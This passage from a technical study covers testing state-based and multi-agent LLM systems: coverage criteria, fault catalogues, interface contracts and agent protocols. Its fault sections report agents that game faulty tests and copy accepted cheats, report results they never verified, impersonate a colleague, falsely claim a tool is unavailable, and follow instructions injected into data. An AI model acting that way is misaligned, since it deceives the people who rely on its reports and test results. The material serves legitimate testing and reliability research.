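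Sequences of two transitions were clearly too short. Otherwise, the oracle mattered more than the coverage criterion. Going from all transitions to transition pairs multiplied the number of tests by more than eight without finding any more faults, while switching to the weak oracle reduced the number of faults found by at least three under every criterion. For example, one engineer had given a variable the same value in two states that required different values, so the controller could be in the right state and still have the wrong data.

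With the weak oracle, transition-pair suites found 73% of the faults on average and all-transitions suites found 80%, even though transition-pair coverage subsumes all-transitions coverage. Two suites can run the same transition after different events and with different data, so a suite that meets more coverage obligations may still miss a fault that a smaller suite happens to trigger.

The study covers only 15 faults, all from one change to one program, so it can't show how the criteria rank in general. Holt and colleagues report that round-trip coverage found between 22% and 90% of faults in earlier studies. In one comparison it found 88%, while random tests found 69%. *Assessing and improving state-based class testing* reports three experiments in which, in most cases, state-based tests were unlikely to catch most of the faults by themselves. It recommends adding functional tests, which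 check the program's results against its requirements.

### Events that a state does not specify

The other eleven ABB faults were sneak paths, in which the program reacts to an event that the model doesn't specify for the current state. Holt and colleagues wrote one test for each of the controller's 68 states, which put the controller in that state and sent it every event not specified there. The tests found all eleven faults and took an estimated 2,200 seconds with the strict oracle.

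Holt and colleagues deduced that the other six kinds of suite would miss all eleven of these faults, without running them to check. They reasoned that tests derived from specified transitions never send an unspecified event and so can't detect a reaction to one. Such faults can be common, since they made up 42% of those the engineers introduced in the study.

A state diagram doesn't show these missing transitions, but a table with a row for each state and a column for each event does, as TMAP's *State Transition Testing* points out. The Timer from the alternating bit protocol has three states and can receive three events:

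| State | `start` | `cancel` | `extTimeout` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | go to Running | unspecified | unspecified |
| Running | unspecified | go to Stopped | go to Timeout |
| Timeout | unspecified | unspecified | unspecified |

If $S$ is the set of states, $E$ the set of events the component can receive, and $D$ the set of state-event combinations with a specified transition, the number of unspecified combinations is

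$$|S|\cdot|E|-|D|=3\cdot3-3=6.$$

In one of the six, `start` reaches a Timer that is already running, so testing it would show how the Timer behaves after a missing `cancel`.

The same subtraction works for the airline's tools. Three agents and two tools make six combinations, and the pipeline permits two, which leaves the four forbidden pairings in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's list of obligations. Here, however, the agent itself produces the unwanted event. A tester can send `start` to a Timer directly but can't make the triage agent call `update_seat`. The tester can only write passenger messages that might lead the agent to make the call, then check the trace.

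These counts are possible because the states and events are finite. If the implementation also has no more than a known number of states, a finite suite can detect every deviation from a finite state machine. But a passenger's message can be any text. If each distinct text counts as an event, the table has infinitely many columns, and no suite can try every unspecified combination. Grouping messages into a finite number of classes makes the table finite, but a test then sends only one or a few of the many messages in a class.

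Sneak-path tests also need an expected result, so someone has to decide what a component should do for each unspecified combination of state and event. Holt and colleagues follow the usual convention that the component should ignore the event. That suits a safety controller that must not change mode unexpectedly, but van Cuyck and colleagues' parking component, which ignores the sensor's beep, would pass a sneak-path test under the same convention.

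### Faults that the model does not represent

A coverage percentage depends on how the engineer drew the model. If the airline's engineer had drawn one booking state instead of three, the handoff would have two feasible pairs, and two tests could cover 100% of them. With three booking states, the same two tests on the same software would cover two of six pairs, or 33%.

Brandán Briones, Brinksma and Stoelinga criticise coverage measures for depending on how the model or program is written. Weißleder (2010), in *Test Models and Coverage Criteria for Automatic Model-Based Test Generation*, makes use of this dependence by transforming a state machine so that a weak criterion on the new machine has the same effect as a strong criterion on the original. A tester whose tool offers only the weak criterion can therefore still get the stronger tests by changing the model.

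Holt and colleagues measured the effect of a less detailed model by removing the inner states from the ABB statechart, which left 21 states and 86 transitions in the flat version. Averaged over the six criteria and with the strict oracle, testing effort fell by 85% and the number of faults found by 24%. Fault detection fell most for the all-transitions suites, from nearly all the faults to 26%. But nearly half the tests in these suites couldn't run, because the coarser model included paths that the program didn't allow with the available test data. The drop therefore reflects both missing detail and missing tests. Round-trip suites from the coarse model still found 13 of the 15 faults, so leaving out detail can be a reasonable trade-off if the criterion is demanding enough.

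Stronger criteria can't make up for every detail missing from the model. For example, suppose two passengers have both given their confirmation numbers, and one asks for seat 14C while the other asks for a seat beside 14C. If the model has one event for "passenger names a seat", both conversations follow the same path. A suite that contains only the direct request can then satisfy every criterion, including path coverage, even if the booking agent always mishandles the request for a neighbouring seat. In general, if two runs follow the same path in the model, no criterion based on that model can require both.

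Model-based tests can detect missing code, as they did for the missing transition at ABB, because they are generated from a model that includes the transition. Cling's criterion could not require that test, since it lists only branches that exist in the code. It can, however, list a branch that the programmer added and that no model includes.

Adding data to the criterion can help it represent more faults. *Combining UML sequence and state machine diagrams for data-flow based integration testing* (2012) describes a method that follows values from where the program sets them to where it uses them. In a small case study, the method appeared more cost-effective than the closest existing approach, which considered only the order of execution. For the airline, such a criterion would require a test in which the flight number set during the handoff reaches `update_seat`. The demonstration's flight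 number is random, but the test would still pass unless the oracle compared that number with the passenger's actual flight.

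## Interaction faults between language-model agents

How much detail a model can leave out depends on which faults occur in practice. *A Study of Integration Testing and Software Regression at the Integration Level* (Leung and White, 1990) identifies the common faults in conventional software. Wild, citing that paper, names three kinds that emerge only in integration testing: interface mismatches, misinterpretations and incorrectly coded interactions. The account service that couldn't read the gateway's identifiers had an interface mismatch. The navigation software could read the number it received but misinterpreted its units, taking pound-seconds for newton-seconds. A Transmitter that never sends `cancel` to its Timer contains an incorrectly coded interaction.

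These classes assume that a programmer wrote the interaction in advance. In an agent pipeline, a language model writes each message during the run, so a misunderstanding can occur in one run but not the next. A message can also change how the receiving agent behaves even when the agent understands it correctly, and none of the three classes covers this.

### What failed runs contain

The best-known catalogue of agent failures is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built by reading traces from seven frameworks for multi-agent programs. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages below are shares of all the failures labelled in 1,642 traces:

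| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | actions that don't match the reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
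| Verification | 23.5% | incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Human annotators applied the definitions consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A language model using the same definitions reached 0.77, good enough to label far more traces than people could read.

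In one of the traces, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read the documentation, which required a phone number, but used the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor about the mismatch. The trace records the failed login as an error, but nothing in it marks the missing warning.

A MAST label describes a symptom, and the same symptom can have different origins. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the fault entered. Of these runs, 44 were labelled "incorrect verification". The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact or result in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. These counts are less reliable than the MAST labels because the annotator was a language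 model, and Wang and colleagues report no figure for its agreement with humans.

### Marks in the sequence of events

To judge a method based on state models, it's more useful to sort faults by what they do to the sequence of events. Suppose a tester reduces a run $r$ to the sequence $\pi(r)$ of its event names: which agent messaged or handed off to which, which tool ran, and how the run ended. Let $C(x)$ be the set of sequences that correct runs can produce on the test input $x$. A fault leaves a mark if

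$$\pi(r)\notin C(x).$$

If a faulty run and a correct run have the same sequence, no oracle that reads only event names can tell them apart.

*When Agentic Executions Fail (2026)* provides some evidence that this distinction matters in practice. Its benchmark contains 275 traces from five multi-agent systems and covers ten types of runtime fault. Giving a detector a matching reference trace improved its results by up to 55 points for context overflow, where the text exceeds what the model can take in, and also helped with some routing and delay faults. It didn't help with faults whose detection requires a judgment about meaning or policy.

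The faults in the trace studies fall into five groups: wrong order or routing, wrong tools or arguments, failure to stop, lost or distorted meaning, and influence. A single run can contain several.

### Wrong order or routing

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

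A message sent to the wrong recipient can be detected only if the statechart model has a separate event for each recipient. With a single event called "ask a colleague", the message looks correct. Routing errors inside the airline pipeline are similarly hard to detect. If triage sends a baggage question to seat booking, it uses a permitted handoff, so the tester can detect the error only by knowing where that question should have gone.

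Agents can also act too early or skip an interaction altogether. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents. Lead agents routinely submitted the final work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. The order of the submission and the reply makes this fault easy to recognise. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so these faults aren't confined to the older models used in much of the earlier research.

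In another run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not received an expert's report and a sales file. Other agents held both documents, but the first agent had never contacted them. Whether lead agents made contact depended mostly on whether the task named the documents that others held. A coverage test that names the right colleague can therefore exercise the handoff without testing whether the agent would make contact unprompted.

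### Wrong tools or malformed arguments

A missing tool call can be as easy to see in a trace as a call to a forbidden tool. In the runs Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents handling customer records logged a status of pending because a tool "did not issue records", although they had not yet called it.

Bad arguments are harder to detect because event names don't include arguments. If the tool rejects a bad argument, the error appears in the sequence of events. But Wang and colleagues found agents passing placeholders such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` and `path_to_local_copy` to tools that then reported success. These calls produce the same sequence of events as correct calls, although a simple check of the argument values would catch these two placeholders.

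Agents can also be wrong about which tools they have. One agent could fetch web pages with shell scripts but reported that it had no access because its browser tool was off. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that other agents accept such reports and do not try again. The trace contains no failed attempt, so the tester has to know that the fetch was possible to recognize the fault.

### Failure to stop

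Repetition is one of the few faults that are easier to see when the tester looks only at events and ignores the text of the messages. An agent that asks the same question in ten different wordings produces the same event ten times. But a finite test can't prove that a run would never end, so the tester has to choose a limit on the number of repetitions or on the running time.

Detecting a loop doesn't necessarily fix it. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs several specialist agents, and a progress ledger flags loops. Wang and colleagues found that the orchestrator typically changed its next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind the loop, so the loop returned in a different form. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe entire teams of agents that kept sending each other inquiries and never submitted anything.

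A run can also end incorrectly. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, a public collection of failures, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of them, the program surrounding the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the text of the traces, so this result doesn't depend on their annotator. A state model that requires an agent to send the final answer would also have exposed the fault, since that event is missing.

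### Lost or distorted meaning

In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the user's task or a different task. The agents then worked on the wrong question, and in some runs a verifier approved their solution. The handoff, work, verification and final answer can still occur in the right order, so the sequence of events may be the same as in a successful run.

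Smaller distortions are enough to cause harm. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents delegating part of a task often dropped, narrowed or broadened its conditions, such as a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or a requirement for approval. A purchase above the ceiling uses the same messages and tools as a purchase below it, so the sequence of messages and tool calls doesn't reveal the violation. If an agent drops an approval requirement, however, the approval step is missing from that sequence.

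Another common fault is that an agent reports something it never established. This was the original fault in 26% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances it had received were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in a sequential pipeline, where later stages committed to a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

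The agents that received these errors could have checked them. Of the 95 failed runs, 68 contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' much larger collection, no agent refetched a document or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. The trace therefore often contains the evidence needed to detect these faults, but in the text of the messages.

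The Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data had the same kind of fault, but in that case a written specification defined the correct unit. A developer surveyed in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) suggested separating syntax failures from failures of meaning in agent systems as well.

### Influence

Sometimes the receiver understands a message correctly and then behaves worse because of it. The clearest experiments on this are in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test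 or stop and report the problem.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Among agents with an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These agents all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with fixed weights, and were all instructed not to cheat.

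One possible explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while team agents with an empty record who were not told this cheated in four of 68. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, and an agent that reads a rejected cheat still sees working code that passes the faulty test. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then had the cheat in their record also cheated. Both the permission and the example probably contribute to the copying.

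The effect also persisted in later work. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record in 70% of cases, compared with 32% when its first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the conversation itself.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent received the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

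Warnings helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was marked as accepted. Testing the warning in only one of these situations would miss the difference. The receiving coverage criterion would require testing it in both if the statechart had a state for each.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most experiments began with a planted cheat. The experiments show that seeing an accepted cheat can influence a model very strongly, but they do not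 measure how often this influence starts in deployed pipelines.

Cheating leaves a misleading trace in a state model. Honest and cheating agents can both read the record, write code, run the tests and submit. If the model includes the test result, the cheating run ends in "accepted" and the honest run in "rejected" or a report of the faulty test. An oracle that treats acceptance as success would therefore pass the cheating run and fail the honest one.

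Agents can also influence each other through disagreement. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several models answer a question and revise their answers over several rounds. Many failures emerged in the second round, when agents first received each other's responses, and groups often suppressed a correct minority answer. An agent can abandon a correct answer even when the messages follow the designed order, so this fault can be detected only by checking the answers.

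### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is a form of influence in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data, such as a web page or a document. It is an interaction fault because the interface delivers data and the receiver treats it as a command. Wang and colleagues' definition of integrity includes the requirement that injected content gain no authority over an agent's actions. Developers in the survey reported injections that spread from one agent to another, so the agent that reads the hidden text may not be the one that causes the harm.

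An injection shows up in the trace only if the resulting behavior changes the events. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, relates failures caused by hidden instructions to several MAST modes, including restarting the conversation, drifting from the task, withholding information and ignoring other agents' input. A restart changes the sequence of events, but leaving one fact out of an otherwise normal reply does not. Similarly, the trace shows an injected call to a forbidden tool, but it may not show that an argument was changed in a permitted call.

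Collections of benchmark failures are a poor guide to how common prompt injections are. Wang and colleagues judged that separating trusted from untrusted information would have addressed the fault in only four of their 95 runs, but all those runs were question-answering or programming tasks in sandboxes.

### Why the frequencies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they count faults differently. MAST's percentages are shares of labels and add up to 100, while other studies report the share of runs that contain a given fault. Pitre and colleagues found failures to recover from errors in 94.9% of failed debates and faulty group decisions in 83.4%. These figures total more than 100% because one debate can have both faults.

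Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to their own runs, which makes a rough conversion possible. They found repeated steps in 33 of 95 runs, or 35%. With an average of 2.9 labels per run, that is about

$$\frac{33}{95\times2.9}\approx12\%$$

of all labels, fairly close to Cemri and colleagues' 15.7%. The same conversion doesn't reconcile the figures for not recognising when to stop. Wang and colleagues found it in five runs, or about 2% of labels, against 12.4% in MAST.

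The systems and tasks also differ. Invented facts or results were the original fault in 39% of the failed runs from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts, but in only 7% of those from Magentic-One. MAST's figures also changed as the collection grew. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an earlier version, based on over 200 traces, that attributed 36.94% of failures to misalignment between agents, compared with 32.3% in the larger set.

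Researchers also disagree about where a fault is. Wang and colleagues compared the origin they had found in each of 88 runs with the step human annotators had marked as decisive. The two coincided in 40 runs, and the origin came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When the origin came earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the decisive step. Two studies might therefore classify the same fault differently, one as a distorted message and the other as a wrong tool call.

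Each source also makes some faults easier to see than others. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures in the research literature with failures reported on GitHub. It warns that differences between the two may reflect what each source makes visible rather than how common the failures are.

Fault counts from failed runs can't show which faults matter most, because successful runs contain faults too. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but persistent misframing of the question occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. To decide which faults to target, a tester would need the same comparison for the pipeline under test, with labels for where each fault began.

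## Interface contracts when the messages are natural language

To find where a fault began, a tester has to know what each message should have contained. An interface contract specifies this. In the airline pipeline, the contract for a handoff is little more than the name of the transfer tool and some English instructions in the agents' prompts.

### Four levels of contract

Bertrand Meyer's design by contract attaches two conditions to an operation. The precondition must hold before the operation starts, and the postcondition must hold when it ends. Beugnard, Jézéquel and colleagues (1999), in *Making components contract aware*, extended the idea to whole components and distinguished four levels of contract:

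| Level | What the contract fixes | Usual form | Example for the airline's seat tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | names and types | interface definition | a call has two strings, a confirmation number and a seat |
| Behavior | what each operation needs and achieves | precondition and postcondition | the seat is free before the call, and the booking has it afterwards |
| Synchronisation | the order of operations | state machine labelled with operations | the handoff supplies a flight number before the first seat change |
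| Quality of service | measurable features such as speed and availability | negotiated limits | the tool answers within two seconds |

Beugnard, Jézéquel and Plouzeau (2010) note in *Contract Aware Components, 10 years after* that tools can usually check syntax and behavior before a program runs, while ordering and quality of service mostly need monitoring during the run. With agents, even syntax needs a check at run time, because the model writes each message during the run, too late for a compiler to check it as it would a programmer's call.

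### Interface automata

An interface automaton is a state machine that describes the order in which a component receives and sends messages. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced it in 2001. Its events are inputs, outputs and internal steps. Mouelhi, Chouali and Mountassir contrast it with the older I/O automata because a component need not accept every input in every state. Omitting an input from a state therefore means assuming that it won't be sent while the component is in that state.

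Suppose the airline's program can start the booking agent either by a transfer from triage or by resuming a saved conversation. Only the transfer sets a flight number.

| Component | From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Waiting | receive `transfer` | Transferred |
| Booking agent | Transferred | send `setFlight` | Ready |
| Booking agent | Waiting | receive `resume` | Ready |
| Booking agent | Ready | send `updateSeat` | Waiting |
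| Seat tool | NoFlight | receive `setFlight` | HasFlight |
| Seat tool | HasFlight | receive `setFlight` | HasFlight |
| Seat tool | HasFlight | receive `updateSeat` | HasFlight |

Let $O_P(v)$ be the outputs that component $P$ can send in state $v$, $I_P(v)$ the inputs it accepts there, and $S$ the events it shares with component $Q$. A combined state $(v,u)$ is illegal if one component can send a shared event that the other doesn't accept:

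$$O_P(v)\cap S\not\subseteq I_Q(u)\quad\text{or}\quad O_Q(u)\cap S\not\subseteq I_P(v).$$

The compatibility check has four steps:

1. Combine the two machines, joining each shared output with its matching input.
2. Mark the illegal states.
3. Mark every state from which the components can reach a marked state without any outside input, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Remove the marked states. The components are compatible if the start state remains.

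In the example, only (Ready, NoFlight) is illegal, because there the agent can send `updateSeat` but the tool doesn't accept it. The components reach it only if the program sends `resume` before any `transfer`. The program can avoid this, so the components are compatible, and the combined automaton gains the rule that the program must not send `resume` before the first `transfer`. The Siemens method would have left the unmatched `updateSeat` out of the global model.

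The components become incompatible if the agent can move from Waiting to Ready on its own, because nothing outside them can then prevent the illegal state and step 3 marks the start state too. This version is more realistic, since a language model can call any available tool at any time. Developers can restore compatibility by withholding the tool until a flight number exists, or by having the tool accept the early call and return an error, as the real `update_seat` does.

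### Expectations from consumers and unit tests

Writing an automaton requires knowledge of both components. In *Consumer-Driven Contracts*, Robinson (2006) proposed that the components that use a service define what they need from it. As Thoughtworks describes the practice, each consumer records its expectations in a separate contract, and the provider runs tests against all of them. In a handoff, the receiving agent is the consumer, so the booking agent's contract could require triage to pass on a confirmation number and any conditions the passenger has set.

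Wild points out that such contracts cover only pairs of components and need someone to maintain them. The method in the thesis instead derives expectations from existing unit tests:

1. Record the messages that each component receives and sends during its unit tests, including the answers from mocks.
2. Connect the components whose interfaces match, and look for chains of recorded behavior that could meet each expectation.
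3. Feed the message that one component sent in its test into the next component's test, and continue along the chain.
4. If the chain ends with a reply to the first component, put it in place of the mock's answer and check whether the original test still passes.

The idea is attractive for natural-language messages because the real reply doesn't have to be identical to the mock's answer, and two good replies rarely have the same wording.

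Wild's demonstration system has five services and 46 unit tests. The tool extracted six expectations from the tests, and Wild wrote two more by hand, each requiring a notification after a certain kind of transfer. Wild then made four faulty versions:

| Seeded fault | Interaction tests run | Failed expectations, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 0 |
| Account service accepts only numeric identifiers | 20 | 6 |
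| Account service calls the wrong address | 66 | 2 |
| Notification service has no tests | 16 | 2 |
| Notification lacks a required account | 84 | 2 |

The tool detected all four faults and raised no false alarms. It generated fewer tests for some faulty versions because it abandons a chain as soon as one link fails. The fault in the last row is the closest to a fault in a natural-language message, because the message has the right form but leaves something out. For this fault, Wild changed the two handwritten expectations rather than the service, and only those two failed. The six expectations extracted from unit tests all passed, so the tool would have missed the omission if nobody had written the requirement down.

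The four-out-of-four result is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere, since Wild built the system, the tests and the faults. At IVU Traffic Technologies, which develops public transport software, only seven components suited the tool. They didn't form a complete chain, so Wild could extract expectations but not verify them. The method can also miss an ordering fault, because when a component needs two replies in a certain order, the generated test supplies them in that order even if the real system doesn't guarantee it.

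For agents, the way assertions are written would matter most. Wild's tool separates assertions that hold for any valid input from those that hold only for the original example, and skips the second kind when it substitutes another message. A test of the booking agent would therefore have to assert that the new seat meets the passenger's conditions, not that the reply matches a stored sentence. The tool must also determine whether a message belongs to the class of inputs that a test covers, and this requires an abstraction function when the message is prose.

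### Syntax and constrained decoding

Syntax is the easiest level to enforce on a language model's messages. The messages are usually written in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a JSON Schema specifies which fields a message must have and which values they may take. A developer can check each message against the schema after the model writes it, or use constrained decoding to prevent the model from generating invalid text.

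A model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let $p(v\mid x)$ be the model's probability for the next token $v$ after the text $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of tokens after which a valid message is still possible. Constrained decoding sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{p(v\mid x)}{\sum_{w\in A(x)}p(w\mid x)}\quad\text{for } v\in A(x).$$

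If the schema requires a row number from 1 to 30 followed by a letter from A to F, a model that has written "14" can continue only with one of those six letters. The message will fit the schema unless the model reaches its token limit before finishing.

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the value but not that it is the right one, so the booking agent could still enter the wife's seat. It can even cause a fault when the seat is a required field and the passenger hasn't named one, because every valid message then contains an invented seat. The schema should therefore include a value for "not stated".

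### What agent protocols leave as free text

Two open standards now define many agent interfaces. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another whose internals it can't see.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives each tool a unique name and a schema for its arguments. A schema for the result is optional, but if there is one, the server must follow it and the client should check that it did. Even typed fields can depend on prose. In the weather tool example, the location can be any string, and the request for a city name or zip code appears only in an English description. Model Context Protocol (2026) now allows every keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, so developers can write conditional rules such as "a message that requests a seat change must include a fee limit".

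The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets few rules about the order of calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the session header, so each request is self-contained. A server that keeps shopping baskets returns an identifier for each new basket, and the model has to copy it into later calls. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string, so if a customer has two baskets, a call with the wrong basket's identifier is still valid.

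A2A specifies more of the message order. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a task moves through defined states such as working, input required and completed, and a completed task can't accept another message. A streaming agent must send either a single message or a task followed by updates. According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, servers tolerated a mixture of the two before version 1.0 but now raise an error. Interface automata would suit these rules well.

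The content of an A2A message is much freer. Each part of a message contains exactly one of text, raw bytes, a URL or structured data. The structured data can be any JSON value, and an agent's published list of skills has no field for a schema. Ghumare's sample client sends the text "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". The protocol defines the message structure around this text, but the condition about tolls is prose.

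| Item | Typed by the protocol or a schema | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool definition | name, argument schema, optional result schema | title, description |
| MCP tool call | tool name, arguments | the content of any unrestricted string argument |
| MCP tool result | error flag, kind of content, structured result if it has a schema | text results, explanations of errors |
| A2A message | identifiers, sender's role, kind of each part | text parts |
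| A2A task | identifiers, state, time of last change | text of status messages |
| A2A agent card | addresses, versions, optional features, media types | descriptions of the agent and its skills, example requests |

A2A also distinguishes messages from artifacts, which carry a task's results. A client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some status messages, so the specification forbids clients from relying on messages to deliver critical information. For example, a booking agent could correctly warn in a status message that a seat costs extra, but the client might never receive it.

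### Behavioral contracts for agents

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to add the levels that the protocols leave open. The simplest is in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), which gives each role a contract

$$C=(\text{name},\mathcal I_C,\mathcal O_C),$$

where $\mathcal I_C$ lists the documents or data the agent must receive and $\mathcal O_C$ those it must produce. A reviewer, for example, must produce a review log. Software can easily check that the log exists, but a log that approves broken code also satisfies the contract.

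*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) specifies the order of tool calls. Its system, ContrAgent, uses contracts with an assumption and a guarantee, both written in temporal logic. A guarantee that every seat change must lead to a confirmation could be written

$$\Box(\text{update}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{confirm}),$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". The contract is idle until the agent changes a seat, then active until the confirmation arrives. It can't fail before the run ends, because the agent might still confirm. By contrast, a rule that the agent must look up the fee before changing the seat fails as soon as the agent skips the lookup.

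For quality of service, *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets resource and time limits that also apply when agents delegate work. Stopping a model partway through a response would need support from the model's provider.

All these rules face a difficulty that Meyer's contracts didn't have, because LLM agents can give different outputs for identical inputs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) notes that design by contract assumes the outputs will be identical. It replaces preconditions with requirements for evidence and authority, and has a control point outside the agent enforce invariants (conditions that must always hold). For a seat change, that control point could require proof of the fee and of the passenger's consent. External enforcement helps here because an agent that misread the passenger would probably repeat the mistake when checking its own work.

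Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) responds to the randomness with a probabilistic notion of satisfying a contract. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) examines what happens when several agents with such contracts work together. Suppose three agents each meet their contract in 95% of runs. If their failures were independent, all three would succeed in $0.95^3\approx86\%$ of runs. Without that assumption, the probability can lie anywhere in the range

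$$1-3(1-0.95)=0.85\ \le\ P(\text{all three})\ \le\ 0.95.$$

Agents built on the same model might well misread the same sentence, so it is risky to assume their errors are independent. Even a run in which all three agents succeed can contain an interaction fault that no contract covers.

### A booking that loses its condition

Suppose a passenger writes: "Booking LX4T9Q. Please move me to an aisle seat near the front, but only if it costs nothing." The developer has added typed data to the handoff, and triage sends `{"confirmation": "LX4T9Q", "request": "aisle seat near the front"}`. The booking agent chooses 4C, which costs $30, and the tool makes the change.

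The passenger has a seat on terms that the request ruled out, even though the message satisfies its schema. The transfer, flight number, seat change and confirmation also come in the required order, and the tool responds within its time limit. The seat tool's behavioral contract holds too, because 4C was free before the call and is assigned to the booking afterwards.

A stricter check of the handoff message alone could not find this fault. Let $m_1$ be the passenger's request and $m_2$ the same request without its last clause. Triage sends the same handoff $h$ for both, but $h$ is correct only for $m_2$. Any check $\varphi(h)$ of the handoff alone must therefore accept both or reject both. The contract needs a relation $R(m,h)$ between the message triage receives, $m$, and the handoff it sends, $h$, with $R(m_1,h)$ false and $R(m_2,h)$ true. In Meyer's terms, this relation is a postcondition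 on the triage agent.

A developer can make part of the relation easy to check by adding a required field, `max_fee`, which holds either an amount or "no limit". Constrained decoding then ensures that triage fills it in. If triage writes 0, ordinary code can compare the limit with the fee for 4C and refuse the change. If triage wrongly writes "no limit", the message is still valid, but the mistake is now in a field that a program can read. In a test, the tester wrote the passenger's request and knows the field should contain 0, so a simple comparison finds the fault. In live use, nobody has recorded the right value, so a person or another model would have to judge what the passenger meant.

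### Whether prose can have a finite specification

A natural-language interface can have a finite specification, even though people can phrase a request in countless ways. The schema `{"type": "string"}` is a finite specification of infinitely many messages, and "pass on every condition the passenger sets" is a finite rule about their content. Models also limit the length of their input, so the number of possible messages is technically finite, though far too large to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20}=10^{100}$ sequences of only 20 tokens.

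A more careful version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that no manageable set of rules that ordinary code can check will accept exactly the handoffs that preserve the passenger's meaning. A field for the fee limit doesn't cover "not an exit row", and adding one for exit rows still doesn't cover "only if my daughter can move too". However many fields the developer adds, some passenger will probably set a condition that none of them can express.

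But a contract can be useful without being complete. Let $G$ be the set of acceptable pairs of request and handoff, and let $C_1,\ldots,C_n$ be the sets of pairs that satisfy each rule. If every acceptable pair satisfies every rule, then

$$G\subseteq C_1\cap\cdots\cap C_n.$$

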